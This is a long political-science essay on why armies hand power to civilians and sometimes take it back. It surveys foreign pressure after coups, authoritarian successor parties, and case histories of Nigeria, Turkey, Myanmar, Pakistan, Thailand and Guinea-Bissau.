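Their conclusion came out of a research project that had considered foreign influence. The international environment was the first of three main topics at its 1980 conference, according to Middlebrook's *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*. Some participants argued that rich democracies put pressure on poorer countries, sometimes only by example, to adopt similar political arrangements. Laurence Whitehead, who organised the conference, later gave foreign influence more weight. He estimated that nearly two-thirds of the democracies existing in 1990 owed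 their origins at least partly to imposition or intervention from abroad. But his count includes former colonies and countries defeated in the Second World War, which are little evidence of how to persuade an army to leave office.

Geoffrey Pridham, who studied southern Europe, argued that researchers had neglected the international context. Huntington listed policy changes by outside powers, including the Community and the United States, among the main causes of the democratisations that began in 1974. By the mid-1990s, Schmitter himself thought it was time to reconsider the question.

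The disagreement is partly about timing. O'Donnell and Schmitter's strongest claim concerns how transitions begin, and Portugal, Greece and Spain support it, since the Community did not start any of their transitions. Pridham's argument is stronger for what came next, when new governments had to keep the support of business and the army. South Korea is an intermediate case, because American pressure helped the officers who opposed martial law, but they already had their own reasons to oppose it.

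### Elections after coups

Goemans and Marinov's *Electoral Reversals* (2011) later tested outside influence on a much larger set of cases, more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Most successful coups before 1990 left their leaders durably in power, whereas 74% of those after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. The published version, *Coups and Democracy*, reaches the same conclusion but puts the dividing line at 1991.

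Foreigners can rarely act fast enough to stop a coup, but they have months or years to influence what its leaders do next. In Goemans and Marinov's model, a leader compares his chance of surviving without an election with how much he values the policies an elected government would adopt. Suppose holding on to power is worth 1 to him and an elected government's policies are worth 0.5. If he has a 60% chance of surviving without an election, he stays. If donors threaten to cut off aid and his chance falls to 40%, he does better by calling an election. Some coups are also not worth attempting if their leaders expect to have to hold an election.

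Countries more dependent on Western aid held elections sooner after coups, but only once the Cold War was over. Donors gave aid during the Cold War too, so the difference is probably that they later began to ask for elections. But the end of the Cold War also changed other things, such as how many neighbouring countries were democracies, and aid dependence measures pressure only indirectly.

Elections do not always produce a lasting democracy. *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* (Chacha and Powell, 2016) reports that only 16% to 25% of countries were democracies five years after a coup, depending on the data set. That range covers a longer period than the 74% figure, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide.

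Chacha and Powell argue that trade can push soldiers out of power without any threat from abroad. Coups frighten investors and trading partners, and officers in an open economy lose more by staying. In their study of 148 successful coups in dictatorships, the predicted probability that a country would be a democracy three years later was 9% at the 20th percentile of trade and 45% at the 80th. The result held for windows of two to five years.

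The trade variable is the total value of imports and exports, which is higher in large countries whether or not they depend on trade. Another measure, based on life insurance contracts, raises the predicted probability from 7% to over 90%. That increase seems too large to take literally with so few successful transitions. The direction of the results is plausible, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

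Condemnation from abroad can also backfire. There is evidence that coup leaders tend to move towards elections when foreign democracies support them, and towards authoritarian rule when they are condemned and have to find other ways to survive.

### Sanctions on the juntas of the 2020s

Sanctions have more often extracted promises from the recent juntas than removed the juntas from power. In January 2022, after Mali's junta proposed to delay elections for up to five years, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. Large crowds rallied in support of the junta. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions that July in return for a promise of elections by early 2024, but the junta later postponed them. In July 2025 it gave its leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term without an election.

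After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed similar sanctions and threatened to invade, and Nigeria stopped supplying the country with electricity. The bloc lifted most of these measures in February 2024, although the deposed president was still a prisoner and the junta had set no election date. By then Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, which they formally did in January 2025. Russia offered them weapons and soldiers. The European Community had leverage over Spain because it offered a benefit that Spaniards wanted and could not get elsewhere, whereas these juntas could present leaving ECOWAS as an act of independence.

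Western sanctions on Myanmar's army and its companies did not make the generals who seized power in 2021 share it. The generals dissolved the party that had won the previous election, then began holding a new one in December 2025, which the army's own party won.

Gabon's soldiers held an election less than two years after their coup of August 2023, but the coup leader, Brice Oligui Nguema, stood and won about 95% of the vote. Guinea's coup leader also stood and won in December 2025. The African Union's rules bar coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow, yet the Union readmitted Gabon within weeks of the vote. Tansey had already warned in *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* that international rules excluding coup leaders from future politics had not lived up to their promise.

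## Parties through which outgoing rulers keep influence

The coup leaders of Gabon and Guinea kept power by standing for election themselves. Rulers who leave government can still have influence if politicians they trust sit in the next parliament. Political scientists call the parties that provide those politicians successor parties. Loxton's *Authoritarian Successor Parties Worldwide* (2016) defines them as parties that emerge from an authoritarian regime and operate after a transition to democracy.

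Many successor parties governed under the dictatorship and carried on afterwards, sometimes with a new name. Poland's former Communists did this, as did the Democratic Social Party (PDS), which had supported Brazil's generals in Congress. Regime insiders founded others when they expected the dictatorship to end, or soon after it did. Jaime Guzmán and other Pinochet supporters set up Chile's Independent Democratic Union (UDI) in 1983, and former ministers of Franco, led by Manuel Fraga, founded Spain's People's Alliance in 1976. Loxton counts only heads of state, ministers and senior security officials as insiders, so he leaves out Portugal's PPD, whose founders had sat in the dictatorship's parliament but never held high office.

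Loxton looked at 65 countries that became democracies between 1974 and 2010. In 47 of them, a successor party won at least 10% in a national election. In 36, a successor party won the presidency or the prime minister's office after the transition, though a few of these parties had never lost that office. The shares are lower without the former communist countries. Of the remaining 46 countries, 31 had a successor party that reached the 10% threshold, and 22 had one that won the presidency or the prime minister's office. Portugal, Greece, Argentina and Uruguay had none that met his criteria.

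A successor party can win the top office without bringing the old rulers back to power. In Chile, Sebastián Piñera of National Renewal, one of the country's two successor parties, became president in 2010, but he had voted against Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite.

### What former rulers get from a party

The most direct benefit is protection from prosecution. Panama's Democratic Revolutionary Party had been the official party of the dictator Manuel Noriega, whom an American invasion overthrew in 1989. It won the presidency in 1994, and the new president soon pardoned hundreds of former officials for crimes ranging from corruption to murder. A single seat in the legislature can protect one man. Efraín Ríos Montt, a former dictator of Guatemala, had immunity as a congressman until his party did badly in the 2011 election. A court convicted him of genocide in 2013, although the Constitutional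 Court overturned the verdict within days.

A party also gives former rulers a career. Hugo Banzer, Bolivia's dictator from 1971 to 1978, founded a party after another officer overthrew him, and was elected president in 1997. Loxton lists six former dictators who have done this since the 1970s. Few officers can hope to become president, but a party can offer them seats in parliament, ministries and jobs in local government.

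People who expect to win some elections have less reason to overthrow democracy. In Spain, Antonio Tejero ran for parliament from prison in October 1982, 20 months after storming it. His party won about 0.1% of the vote, while the People's Alliance won 26%. An openly Francoist party lost its only seat and dissolved. Most voters who missed Franco evidently preferred the People's Alliance, which had a chance of winning. Its leader, Manuel Fraga, had helped write the constitution.

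### What a party inherits

New parties usually spend years building a reputation and an organisation, but a party that grows out of an authoritarian regime may start with both. Loxton calls these advantages "authoritarian inheritance". The most valuable is often a reputation for growth or order. In Chile's 1988 plebiscite, 44% of valid votes were for keeping Pinochet in power, and in a 2006 survey 55% of South Koreans had a favourable opinion of Park Chung-hee.

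Some parties take over the outgoing regime's local networks. Pinochet's government appointed mayors who handed out aid in poor districts, and many of them later joined the UDI and brought their followers with them. In El Salvador, the founders of the right-wing party ARENA turned a paramilitary network, which the army had used for spying and killing, into a get-out-the-vote organisation. Parties can also get money from businesses that did well under the dictatorship, as in Chile and South Korea. Taiwan's Kuomintang, which ruled alone for decades, owned hundreds of properties and companies.

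Successor parties also have to deal with what their founders did in power. Poland's former Communists renounced the old regime. Panama's party praised its founder, Omar Torrijos, and put all the blame on Noriega. In Suriname, the former dictator Dési Bouterse made the anniversary of his coup a national holiday after he returned to office in 2010.

The juntas in Greece and Argentina had so few successes to point to that their members formed no significant national party. Loxton notes an exception in the Argentine province of Tucumán, where General Antonio Bussi had crushed a guerrilla force as military governor. Voters elected him governor in 1995, and a court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2008.

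### Four countries compared

| Party | Early vote share | Later vote share | Highest office won in later elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile: UDI | 10% (1989) | 25% (2001) | Cabinet posts |
| Spain: People's Alliance, later People's Party | 8% (1977) | 45% (2011) | Prime minister |
| South Korea: ruling party of 1987 and its successors | 37% (1987) | 52% (2012) | President |
| Brazil: PDS, later Progressive Party | 8% (1986) | 11% (1998) | Cabinet posts |
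| Brazil: Liberal Front (PFL), later Democrats | 18% (1986) | 4% (2014) | Vice-president |

The South Korean figures are for presidential elections and the others are for the lower house.

Economic growth partly explains these results. South Korea was booming in 1987, Spain had grown faster than almost any other country between 1960 and 1975, and Chile's economy grew by 6.2% a year in Pinochet's last five years. Brazil's generals left during a debt crisis, with inflation above 200%. The PDS had won 43% in 1982, when the regime still controlled the rules, but the politicians who defected over Maluf's candidacy founded the PFL and took many PDS voters with them.

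Franco's former officials did better at first than Spain's figures suggest. Suárez's party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, was also a successor party by Loxton's definition, and it won the 1977 and 1979 elections with about 35% of the vote each time. It fell to 7% in 1982, which left Fraga with most of the right-wing vote. The People's Party won power in 1996 under José María Aznar, who was too young to have held office under Franco.

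The officers themselves got less from these parties than one would expect from the vote shares. South Korea's ruling party chose Kim Young-sam as its candidate, and he had Chun and Roh arrested. In Brazil, Loxton reports that the PDS and the PFL supported military privileges more than the other main parties did, but a PFL politician was vice-president when Cardoso removed the service chiefs from the cabinet in 1999. The UDI was the most loyal of the four, and Guzmán boasted in 1987 that it was almost alone in opposing changes to the constitution. Even so, it voted in 2005 to abolish the appointed senators, who no longer helped the right. Politicians in these parties had to win elections, and after some years they won few votes by defending old generals.

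Two of the dictatorships' warmest defenders eventually left these parties. Jair Bolsonaro spent most of his career in congress in the PDS's successors and left in 2016, two years before he won the presidency. José Antonio Kast left the UDI the same year and later founded the Republican Party. According to Libertad y Desarrollo (2025), a conservative Chilean think tank, Kast won 24% in the first round of the 2025 election. The UDI's candidate, Evelyn Matthei, won 12%. Her father was the air force commander who had refused to help Pinochet overturn the plebiscite. Loxton would not count the Republicans as a successor party because he excludes parties founded more than one election after the transition.

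### Do armies demand less when they trust a party?

If a party can protect officers, an army with a strong ally should have less need to write protections into law. Self (2022) tests this idea in *Bounded Democratization*. He argues that officers restrict the elections or the institutions that follow when they doubt that a party shares their interests, will survive the transition or can win enough seats to defend them.

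Self measures the restrictions with 19 yes-or-no questions about each transition, covering the executive, the legislature, the elections and the bodies that managed the transition. The questions include whether the army banned important parties or candidates, held seats in the legislature, or designed the electoral system. He combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1. Paraguay's 1993 transition scores low because the army mostly deferred to the ruling party. Thailand's 2007 transition scores highest because the army created an appointed senate and banned leading politicians of the government it had overthrown.

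Nobody has directly measured how much armies trust parties, so Self uses the organisation and strength of the party that governed alongside the army as a proxy. He rates organisation by the party's local offices, control over candidates and links to social groups, and strength by its share of votes and seats and its hold on local government. Where no such party existed, he uses the average organisation of all the parties the army had allowed.

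Self draws on 525 transitions from four overlapping data sets, each with only 52 to 76 transitions from military rule to a more competitive system. In the data set from Geddes and colleagues, which best fits his argument, armies imposed fewer restrictions when the allied party was stronger. This result is statistically significant once he controls for factors such as income, military spending and past coups. Armies also imposed fewer restrictions when the party was better organised, but that result could be due to chance.

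The pattern is slight in the raw numbers. Among the 52 transitions in that data set, armies imposed more restrictions than the median in 15 of the 26 cases with weaker parties and 11 of the 26 with stronger ones. Self does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

He does have some evidence that the army's interests as an institution matter. In a second data set, both strength and organisation are associated with fewer restrictions. The link disappears when he looks only at personal rule by one officer, and mostly disappears in the data set that counts any ruler who was ever an officer. We would expect this if officers restrict elections to protect the army, since a strongman may care more about protecting himself.

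Self presents Uruguay as a case of a strong party and few restrictions, but its generals had no party of their own and insisted on keeping two opposition leaders off the ballot. Chile fits better, because the regime wrote its constitution in 1980, three years before the UDI was founded, when the commanders could not yet rely on a party to protect them. In Myanmar, the army backed a party and also reserved seats for itself in parliament.

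### Giving up control in order to win

Self's study covers armies that had already decided to allow competitive elections. Slater and Wong (2012) try to explain why rulers make that decision. They start from the premise that an army has to leave office when it democratises, whereas a ruling party can win a free election. Some strong parties therefore democratise because they expect to keep governing.

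Slater and Wong argue that a ruling party needs three things to keep its influence after allowing democracy. It needs a big advantage over its rivals, usually from a record of economic development and long control of a capable state. It then needs a clear warning that its best days are over, such as a poor election result, an economic shock, mass protests or pressure from a foreign ally. Finally, its leaders have to decide that reform is the best way to stay in power. Slater and Wong call the period after the warning, but before it is too late to reform, the "bittersweet spot". A party that waits too long may lose everything, as they say South Africa's National Party did.

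Taiwan is Slater and Wong's best case of a ruling party that kept its influence after a democratic transition. The Kuomintang ended martial law in 1987, won the first direct presidential election in 1996 with 54% of the vote, lost in 2000 and returned to power in 2008. Indonesia's Golkar, the party of the dictator Suharto, never won the presidency after the transition but joined one coalition government after another. Slater and Wong think these cases may be exceptions to O'Donnell and Schmitter's rule that transitions begin with divisions inside the regime.

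South Korea fits Slater and Wong's argument less well. They treat its regime as party-led because Roh made the decision to concede as a party leader, but he was also a retired general who had helped lead the 1979 coup. His party also lacked the commanding lead that their argument requires. It had won only 35% of the vote in the 1985 parliamentary election, and Roh needed a split opposition to win the presidency in 1987. Slater and Wong can count the mass protests of June 1987 as a warning, but then it is hard to tell a strong regime that chose to concede from a weak one that got lucky.

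Their predictions have a mixed record. In 2012 they wrote that Singapore's ruling party, after a mild setback the year before, was ideally placed to concede and thrive. The party has changed the system little since then, and it won 66% of the vote in 2025. They also argued that Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance in 1998. It lost power in 2018, and its former leader Najib Razak went to prison for corruption in 2022, roughly the danger they had warned about.

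Michael Miller, a political scientist quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), offers a way to combine the two views. He argues that democratisation is most likely when rulers will lose little power by it, either because they are already weak or because they expect to be strong afterwards. A trusted party reduces what an army loses, so it could make officers more willing to leave and less demanding when they do. Slater and Wong's later book, *From Development to Democracy*, gives weight to rulers' confidence in stability as well as in victory. Confidence in stability seems more relevant to officers, who may not mind which party wins as long as nobody purges the army.

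### Do successor parties help or harm democracy?

Loxton concludes that successor parties both help and harm democracy. They can block trials, defend the old regime's privileges and, at worst, restore authoritarian rule. Joaquín Balaguer in the Dominican Republic, Didier Ratsiraka in Madagascar and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua all won free elections and then undermined later ones. Each had governed undemocratically before, so the former dictators may be to blame rather than their parties.

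These parties can also give voters a stable choice and keep powerful people from trying to wreck the new system. Loxton's main example is Tunisia, where former ministers of the dictatorship founded Nidaa Tounes in 2012 and won the 2014 elections. Egypt's old elite had no comparable party, and many of them supported the army when it overthrew the elected president in 2013. But the benefit in Tunisia did not last. Nidaa Tounes had fallen apart by the 2019 election, and in 2021 President Kais Saied, an outsider with no party, suspended parliament and began ruling by decree.

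Saied's rise is consistent with Loxton's argument that the main threat to democracies now comes from populists who promise to return power to the people and then concentrate it in their own hands (ECPS interview, *Democratic Backsliding Is Driven More by Populism than Authoritarian Successor Parties*).

South Korea's martial law crisis supports both sides of his verdict. Yoon Suk Yeol's party descended directly from Chun's, although Yoon had joined it only in 2021. On the night of 3 December 2024, the party's leader opposed martial law and 18 of its lawmakers voted with the opposition to end it. Four days later, all but three of its lawmakers boycotted the first vote to impeach Yoon, which failed. A week after that, 12 voted to impeach him, and the motion passed with four votes to spare.

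## Armies that handed over power and took it back, 1960 to 2026

The armies that left office in Portugal, Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay, South Korea and Chile have stayed out of government since. The armies of Nigeria, Turkey, Myanmar, Thailand and Pakistan each let civilians govern and then took over again, some of them more than once.

There are four common explanations for why a handover to civilians does not last. Officers may have too little protection and fear what civilians will do to them, or they may keep so much power that civilians never really govern. Elected politicians may govern so badly that people welcome the soldiers back. Or officers who ran the last military government may still hold commands and know how to run another.

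### Nigeria: a handover on schedule

Nigerian officers first took power in January 1966. General Yakubu Gowon, who ruled through the civil war, promised in 1970 to hand over power in 1976. In October 1974 he called that date "unrealistic" and set no new one, and fellow officers removed him the following July. His successor, General Murtala Muhammed, announced a five-stage programme that would end with an elected government by October 1979. Officers killed him in a failed coup in February 1976, but his deputy, General Olusegun Obasanjo, kept to the schedule.

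*The Management of Transition to Civil Rule by the Military in Nigeria* describes how the military handed over power. A committee drafted a constitution, an assembly debated it, and the ruling council made 17 changes. One of them barred legal challenges to the acts of every military government since 1966. The electoral commission registered five parties, each of which revived a political grouping from before the first coup. Shehu Shagari became president on 1 October 1979.

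Shagari governed for four years and three months. Oil income fell sharply, and riots followed the rigged elections of 1983. On 31 December the army overthrew him, and the new ruler, General Muhammadu Buhari, said it had acted to prevent a catastrophe.

Shagari had hardly threatened the army. He told one minister not to pry into its affairs, according to *History of Civil-Military Relations in Nigeria (5)*. When he heard Brigadier Sani Abacha announce the coup on the radio, he did not recognise the name, though Abacha commanded a key brigade near the capital. Buhari had been a state governor and then oil minister under Murtala and Obasanjo. The 1979 handover had sent officers like him back to their units with their ranks and contacts intact.

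### Babangida's moving date

General Ibrahim Babangida overthrew Buhari in August 1985. Amadife counted eight coups and attempted coups in Nigeria by 1992, six of them against military governments. Soldiers had ruled for more than two-thirds of that time, so a coup or attempt was about as likely in a year of military rule as in a year of civilian rule.

Babangida also promised to hand over power but changed the final date four times. According to *The Management of Transition to Civil Rule by the Military in Nigeria*, he issued 57 decrees with 1,174 sections, whereas Obasanjo's regime had relied on two main laws. He banned most former office-holders from standing, rejected all six parties that his electoral commission recommended, and created two of his own, one "a little to the left" and the other "a little to the right". He cancelled the presidential primaries twice, and after the second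 attempt disqualified everyone who had taken part.

The presidential election finally took place on 12 June 1993. Moshood Abiola, a wealthy Yoruba businessman from the south-west, was winning when the regime stopped the count, and Babangida annulled the vote on 23 June. Northerners dominated the officer corps, and *The End of a New Beginning* quotes a party leader who remembered their fear that Abiola would "clean out the army". In 1986 a committee of officials had privately suggested reserving defence, internal affairs and information for the military under an elected government. Babangida never published the committee's report, so nobody knows whether this arrangement would have reassured the officers enough to accept Abiola.

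Babangida left office in August 1993 and put an unelected civilian in charge. Abacha, the defence minister, removed that civilian in November. Abacha planned to stay in power as a civilian president, and all five legal parties had named him as their candidate when he died suddenly in June 1998.

### The exit of 1999

Abacha's successor, General Abdulsalami Abubakar, handed over power in less than a year. In October 1998 a group of retired generals, including Gowon and Babangida, met him to ask for guarantees. According to *The End of a New Beginning*, under the resulting bargain prominent Abacha loyalists got promotions, the government did little to expose stolen money, and nobody faced trial for past abuses. But by the time he left, Abubakar had seized assets worth over $1 billion from Abacha's family and aides.

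The army had influence through the People's Democratic Party, which included a group of retired officers and chose Obasanjo as its candidate, and it did not ask for a veto or seats in parliament. The officers did not trust his main rival for the nomination, who had presented himself as the man for "truly civilian rule". Obasanjo won the February 1999 election, though observers led by former American president Jimmy Carter said irregularities kept them from judging the result accurately.

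Within weeks of taking office on 29 May, Obasanjo retired every officer who had spent six months or more in a military government. He had asked the armed forces to list the officers who had joined coups or gained political posts through them, and Davies quotes him as saying that they compiled the list "not knowing what the list was meant for". Counts of the retired officers range from at least 93, in TheCable's *Obasanjo*, to about 149, in IRIN's *NIGERIA* (1999). His spokesman said the retirements cast no doubt on the officers' integrity and were a sacrifice for democracy.

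Obasanjo later explained that a coup "is punishable by death only if it fails". A plotter who expects to succeed has little reason to fear the penalty. The retirements showed younger officers that even a successful coup could end their careers years later. Officers who had never held a political post could easily tell that the rule did not apply to them. South Korean officers outside Hanahoe had similar reassurance in 1993.

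Obasanjo rewarded both the retired officers and those still serving. The retired officers could go into business or politics, and one of them, David Mark, became president of the Senate. Military spending rose from $793 million in 1998 to more than $2.2 billion in 2002, adjusted for inflation, and the government approved 879 promotions just before Obasanjo's second term began in 2003. A commission investigated the abuses of past regimes, but the government never released its report, and victims got almost nothing from the settlement.

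No military government has ruled Nigeria since. Buhari returned as a civilian and won the presidency in 2015, the first time an opposition party had defeated the ruling party. In 2019 his defence minister was Bashir Magashi, one of the generals Obasanjo had retired (Teniola 2019, *All eyes on Magashi (2)*). Magashi could hold that post only because a civilian president appointed him.

### Turkey's three handovers

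In May 1960 a group of mostly middle-ranking Turkish officers overthrew the elected government of Adnan Menderes, and the following year they hanged him and two of his ministers. The junta expelled 14 members who wanted to stay in power longer. The constitution of 1961 created a National Security Council, through which commanders advised the cabinet, and gave the remaining junta members seats in the Senate for life. The army handed over power after an election in October 1961, although its leader, General Cemal Gürsel, became president. Talat Aydemir, a colonel who had missed the 1960 coup, attempted his own coups in 1962 and 1963.

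In March 1971 Turkey's military commanders forced the prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, to resign by threatening to take over. They left parliament open and governed through cabinets of technocrats. In 1973 parliament refused to elect the army's candidate for president, Faruk Gürler, who had resigned as chief of the general staff to stand. It chose a retired admiral instead, and an election that October brought back party government.

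Fighting between left and right killed thousands of people in Turkey in the late 1970s, and in 1980 parliament spent months failing to elect a president. General Kenan Evren seized power that September. His regime detained hundreds of thousands of people, tortured many of them and executed about 50.

Turkey's generals wrote their protections into a new constitution, which 91% of voters approved in November 1982 after a campaign in which it was illegal to argue against it. The same vote made Kenan Evren, the coup's leader, president for seven years. The constitution required the cabinet to give "priority" to the National Security Council's recommendations, and a provisional article barred any prosecution of the coup's leaders or the governments they had appointed. It also banned the old party leaders from politics for up to ten years, but voters narrowly ended the ban in 1987.

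The generals allowed only three parties to contest the election of November 1983. The party they favoured, led by a retired general, came last with 23%. Turgut Özal's Motherland Party won, although Evren had criticised Özal on television shortly before the vote. Evren let Özal form a government.

For years afterwards the army could get its way without a coup. In 1997 the commanders used the National Security Council to push out Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist prime minister. The council lost much of its power between 2001 and 2004, while Turkey was trying to qualify for European Union membership. A constitutional amendment made it advisory and gave it a civilian majority, and a civilian later became head of its staff. In September 2010, 58% of voters approved amendments that repealed the immunity article.

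The immunity had covered Evren for 28 years. He went on trial in April 2012 with Tahsin Şahinkaya, the former air force commander and the only other surviving member of the junta. Both were too ill to attend and testified by video from hospital. In June 2014 a court sentenced them to life imprisonment, but both died the following year, Evren at 97, while their appeals were pending.

Other trials of Turkish officers had a worse effect. From 2008 prosecutors charged hundreds of serving and retired officers with plotting against the government, and courts convicted many of them on evidence that turned out to be fabricated. Their removal opened senior posts to other officers. In July 2016 a faction of the army attempted a coup that killed about 250 people. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement, and many Turks believe his movement had also helped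 fabricate the evidence in the earlier trials. Most of the high command and crowds of civilians opposed the coup. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and Turkey became more authoritarian under civilian rule.

### Myanmar's constitution of 2008

Few outgoing armies have written themselves stronger protections than Myanmar's. The army had ruled since 1962, and in 1990 it ignored the result of an election that the National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, had won easily. In 2003 the generals announced a seven-step plan for a "discipline-flourishing democracy". They held a referendum on their constitution in May 2008, days after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and claimed 92% support.

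The constitution let the commander-in-chief appoint officers to a quarter of the seats in parliament. Amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes, so none could pass without the support of at least one of those officers. He also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The Home Affairs ministry ran the police and the department that administered every township. Another clause barred anyone with a foreign spouse or child from the presidency, which excluded Suu Kyi because her sons were British.

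Myanmar's army had money that parliament did not control. Fearon and Francois, whose model of elite-led transitions draws on Myanmar, write that foreign investors had to work with two army conglomerates from the early 1990s. An adviser to Suu Kyi guessed that the army's companies controlled about a fifth of the economy. Military-connected firms also dominated the jade trade. The campaign group Global Witness valued jade production in 2014 at $31 billion, about half of official national income, although that estimate may be too high.

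Suu Kyi's party, the NLD, boycotted the 2010 election, which the army's party won. But the reformist president, Thein Sein, let the NLD compete for 45 vacant seats in 2012, and it won 43. In November 2015 it won about three-quarters of the elected seats, and the generals let it form a government.

### The State Counsellor and the coup

Ko Ni, a constitutional lawyer who advised Suu Kyi, noticed that the constitution did not forbid parliament from creating an office above the president. This took only an ordinary law, which the army could not block with its quarter of the seats. The NLD chose one of Suu Kyi's allies as president and made Suu Kyi State Counsellor, the office from which she ran the government. The army had hinted at a coup in January 2016 but did not carry one out. A year later, a gunman killed Ko Ni at Yangon airport. Ko Ni had been working on a new constitution, and police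 named a former lieutenant colonel as the man behind the murder.

Suu Kyi was cautious after that. After the army drove about three-quarters of a million Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017, she defended it abroad. In January 2020 her party proposed 114 constitutional amendments to reduce the army's role, and the officers in parliament vetoed them, roughly as the constitution's drafters had planned.

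In November 2020 the NLD won by an even larger margin, including in places where many soldiers voted. The army held a quarter of the seats in parliament, so it could choose the president if its party won about a third of the elected seats. The party won 33 of 476. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire in July 2021 at 65, and he now had no route to the presidency through parliament.

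Soldiers in Myanmar arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and the president on 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet. The army alleged electoral fraud but never produced convincing evidence. Under the constitution, only the president could declare an emergency and transfer power to the commander. With the president under arrest, the vice-president took his place and signed the order, which gave the coup a legal form. The army had been able to nominate him because of its constitutional guarantees.

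Mass protests in Myanmar turned into a civil war. By March 2026 it had killed nearly 93,300 people and displaced 3.7 million, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar's junta chief expected to hand over top military post* (2026). Resistance forces held at least 40% of the territory. The army's party won elections in December and January, which took place only in areas the army controlled and without the main opposition.

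In February 2026 Min Aung Hlaing created a council with authority over both the army and the administration. He gave up command of the armed forces on 30 March and has since become president. His successor as commander, Ye Win Oo, had led the troops who arrested Suu Kyi, and people who know the army told reporters that he was promoted mainly for his loyalty (The Straits Times, *Myanmar’s former spymaster Ye Win Oo rises to become military chief*, 2026). In November Min Aung Hlaing was still barred from the summit of ASEAN, the regional bloc (Myanmar Now, *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency*, 2026). *Competitive Transition to Civilian Rule* describes a similar "planned withdrawal" in Zaire and Ethiopia, where the military ruler took the title of civilian head of state and the distribution of power barely changed.

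Min Aung Hlaing still took a risk by giving up command of the army. In Pakistan, Pervez Musharraf gave up command in November 2007 to remain president as a civilian. The new army chief did not defend him, and Musharraf resigned nine months later.

### Pakistan and Thailand

Musharraf's fall fits Bell's argument in *Military Disengagement from Politics* that Pakistan's military regimes end when the ruler needs the army to put down protests and the serving generals would rather return to barracks. Internal divisions led Brazil's army to give up power, but they do not explain Pakistan's withdrawals. The serving chief of Pakistan's army has led every successful coup and every withdrawal, and the officers below him have followed. The army ruled from 1958 to 1971, from 1977 to 1988 and from 1999 to 2008, and it remained united after each exit.

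Since 2008 Pakistan's army has gained power without a coup. In January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence for treason against Musharraf, who had died a year earlier. In November 2025 an elected parliament passed the 27th amendment to the constitution, which put the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, in charge of all three services as chief of defence forces. The amendment lets a field marshal keep his rank for life and protects him from criminal prosecution. Removing him takes a two-thirds vote of parliament, while a simple majority of the lower house can remove the prime minister.

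Thailand's generals took power in 2006, returned it after an election in December 2007 and seized it again in 2014. Their 2017 constitution let them appoint 250 senators who, for five years, would vote with the 500 elected members of the lower house to choose the prime minister. In 2019 every senator who voted backed Prayuth Chan-ocha, the leader of the 2014 coup. In 2023 the reformist Move Forward party won the most seats. Its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, had a majority in the lower house, but only 13 senators supported him and he fell 51 votes short. The runner-up party then formed a government with parties close to the army. The senators' power to choose prime ministers expired in 2024.

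### Guinea-Bissau: the date slips again

Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power on 26 November 2025, a day before presidential election results were due. Both the president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, and his challenger, Fernando Dias, had claimed victory. The junta appointed General Horta N'Tam to lead a one-year transition, and ECOWAS suspended the country (Legit.ng's *West African Countries Take Major Decision on Guinea-Bissau After Hostile Military Takeover* (2025)). In August 2026 the junta held a referendum that strengthened the presidency. The opposition had urged voters to boycott it.

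On the first anniversary of the coup, N'Tam issued a decree postponing the elections from 6 December 2026 to 26 November 2028, citing a lack of "technical, material and financial conditions". Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau's military government defends postponement of elections* (2026) lists the work he said remained, including an electoral census, the country's first municipal elections and a smaller parliament with new constituencies. ECOWAS asked the junta to reconsider and offered to help with the practical problems so that the vote could happen sooner (Infobae's *La CEDEAO expresa su "preocupación" por la extensión unilateral de la transición* (2026)). The junta's response to that offer will help show whether preparation is the real obstacle.

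Long lists of reforms do not always delay a handover. Murtala and Obasanjo created seven new states, reorganised local government, held local elections and replaced the constitution, and still met their handover date. But they had come to power partly because Gowon had abandoned his own date, so they knew what fellow officers might do if they delayed. N'Tam has not yet publicly faced that kind of pressure.

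### Weighing the explanations

| Exit | What the army kept | Next military takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1961 | Security council, life seats in the Senate | 1971 |
| Turkey, 1973 | Stronger security council | 1980 |
| Nigeria, 1979 | Legal immunity, with political officers still in the ranks | 1983 |
| Turkey, 1983 | Presidency until 1989, immunity, stronger security council | None, but it forced out a government in 1997 and a faction attempted a coup in 2016 |
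| Nigeria, 1999 | Informal immunity and money, with political officers retired | None |
| Thailand, 2008 | Nearly half the Senate appointed, amnesty for the 2006 coup | 2014 |
| Myanmar, 2011 | A quarter of parliament, three ministries, businesses | 2021 |

Weak guarantees to the army explain few of these takeovers. Shagari left Nigeria's army alone, and Suu Kyi could not change the clauses that protected Myanmar's army. Fear of an elected leader does help explain why Babangida annulled the 1993 election. It also played a part in Pakistan in 1999, when the army took over on the day Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf.

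Chile's army never returned to government, even though it had strong guarantees, which look more dangerous than weak ones. Those guarantees lapsed while the army's allies could still win elections. In Myanmar, the army's party had almost no chance of winning, and the officers refused to let their powers shrink. Self's finding that armies demand less when they have a strong party fits this contrast, though two countries are too few to confirm it.

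Bad civilian government gave soldiers a justification for coups in Turkey in 1980 and Nigeria in 1983, but it does not reliably cause them. European Union observers said Nigeria's 2007 elections were not credible, yet the army did not intervene. In Myanmar, the army seized power after voters had re-elected a disappointing government, so popular disgust cannot have been the reason.

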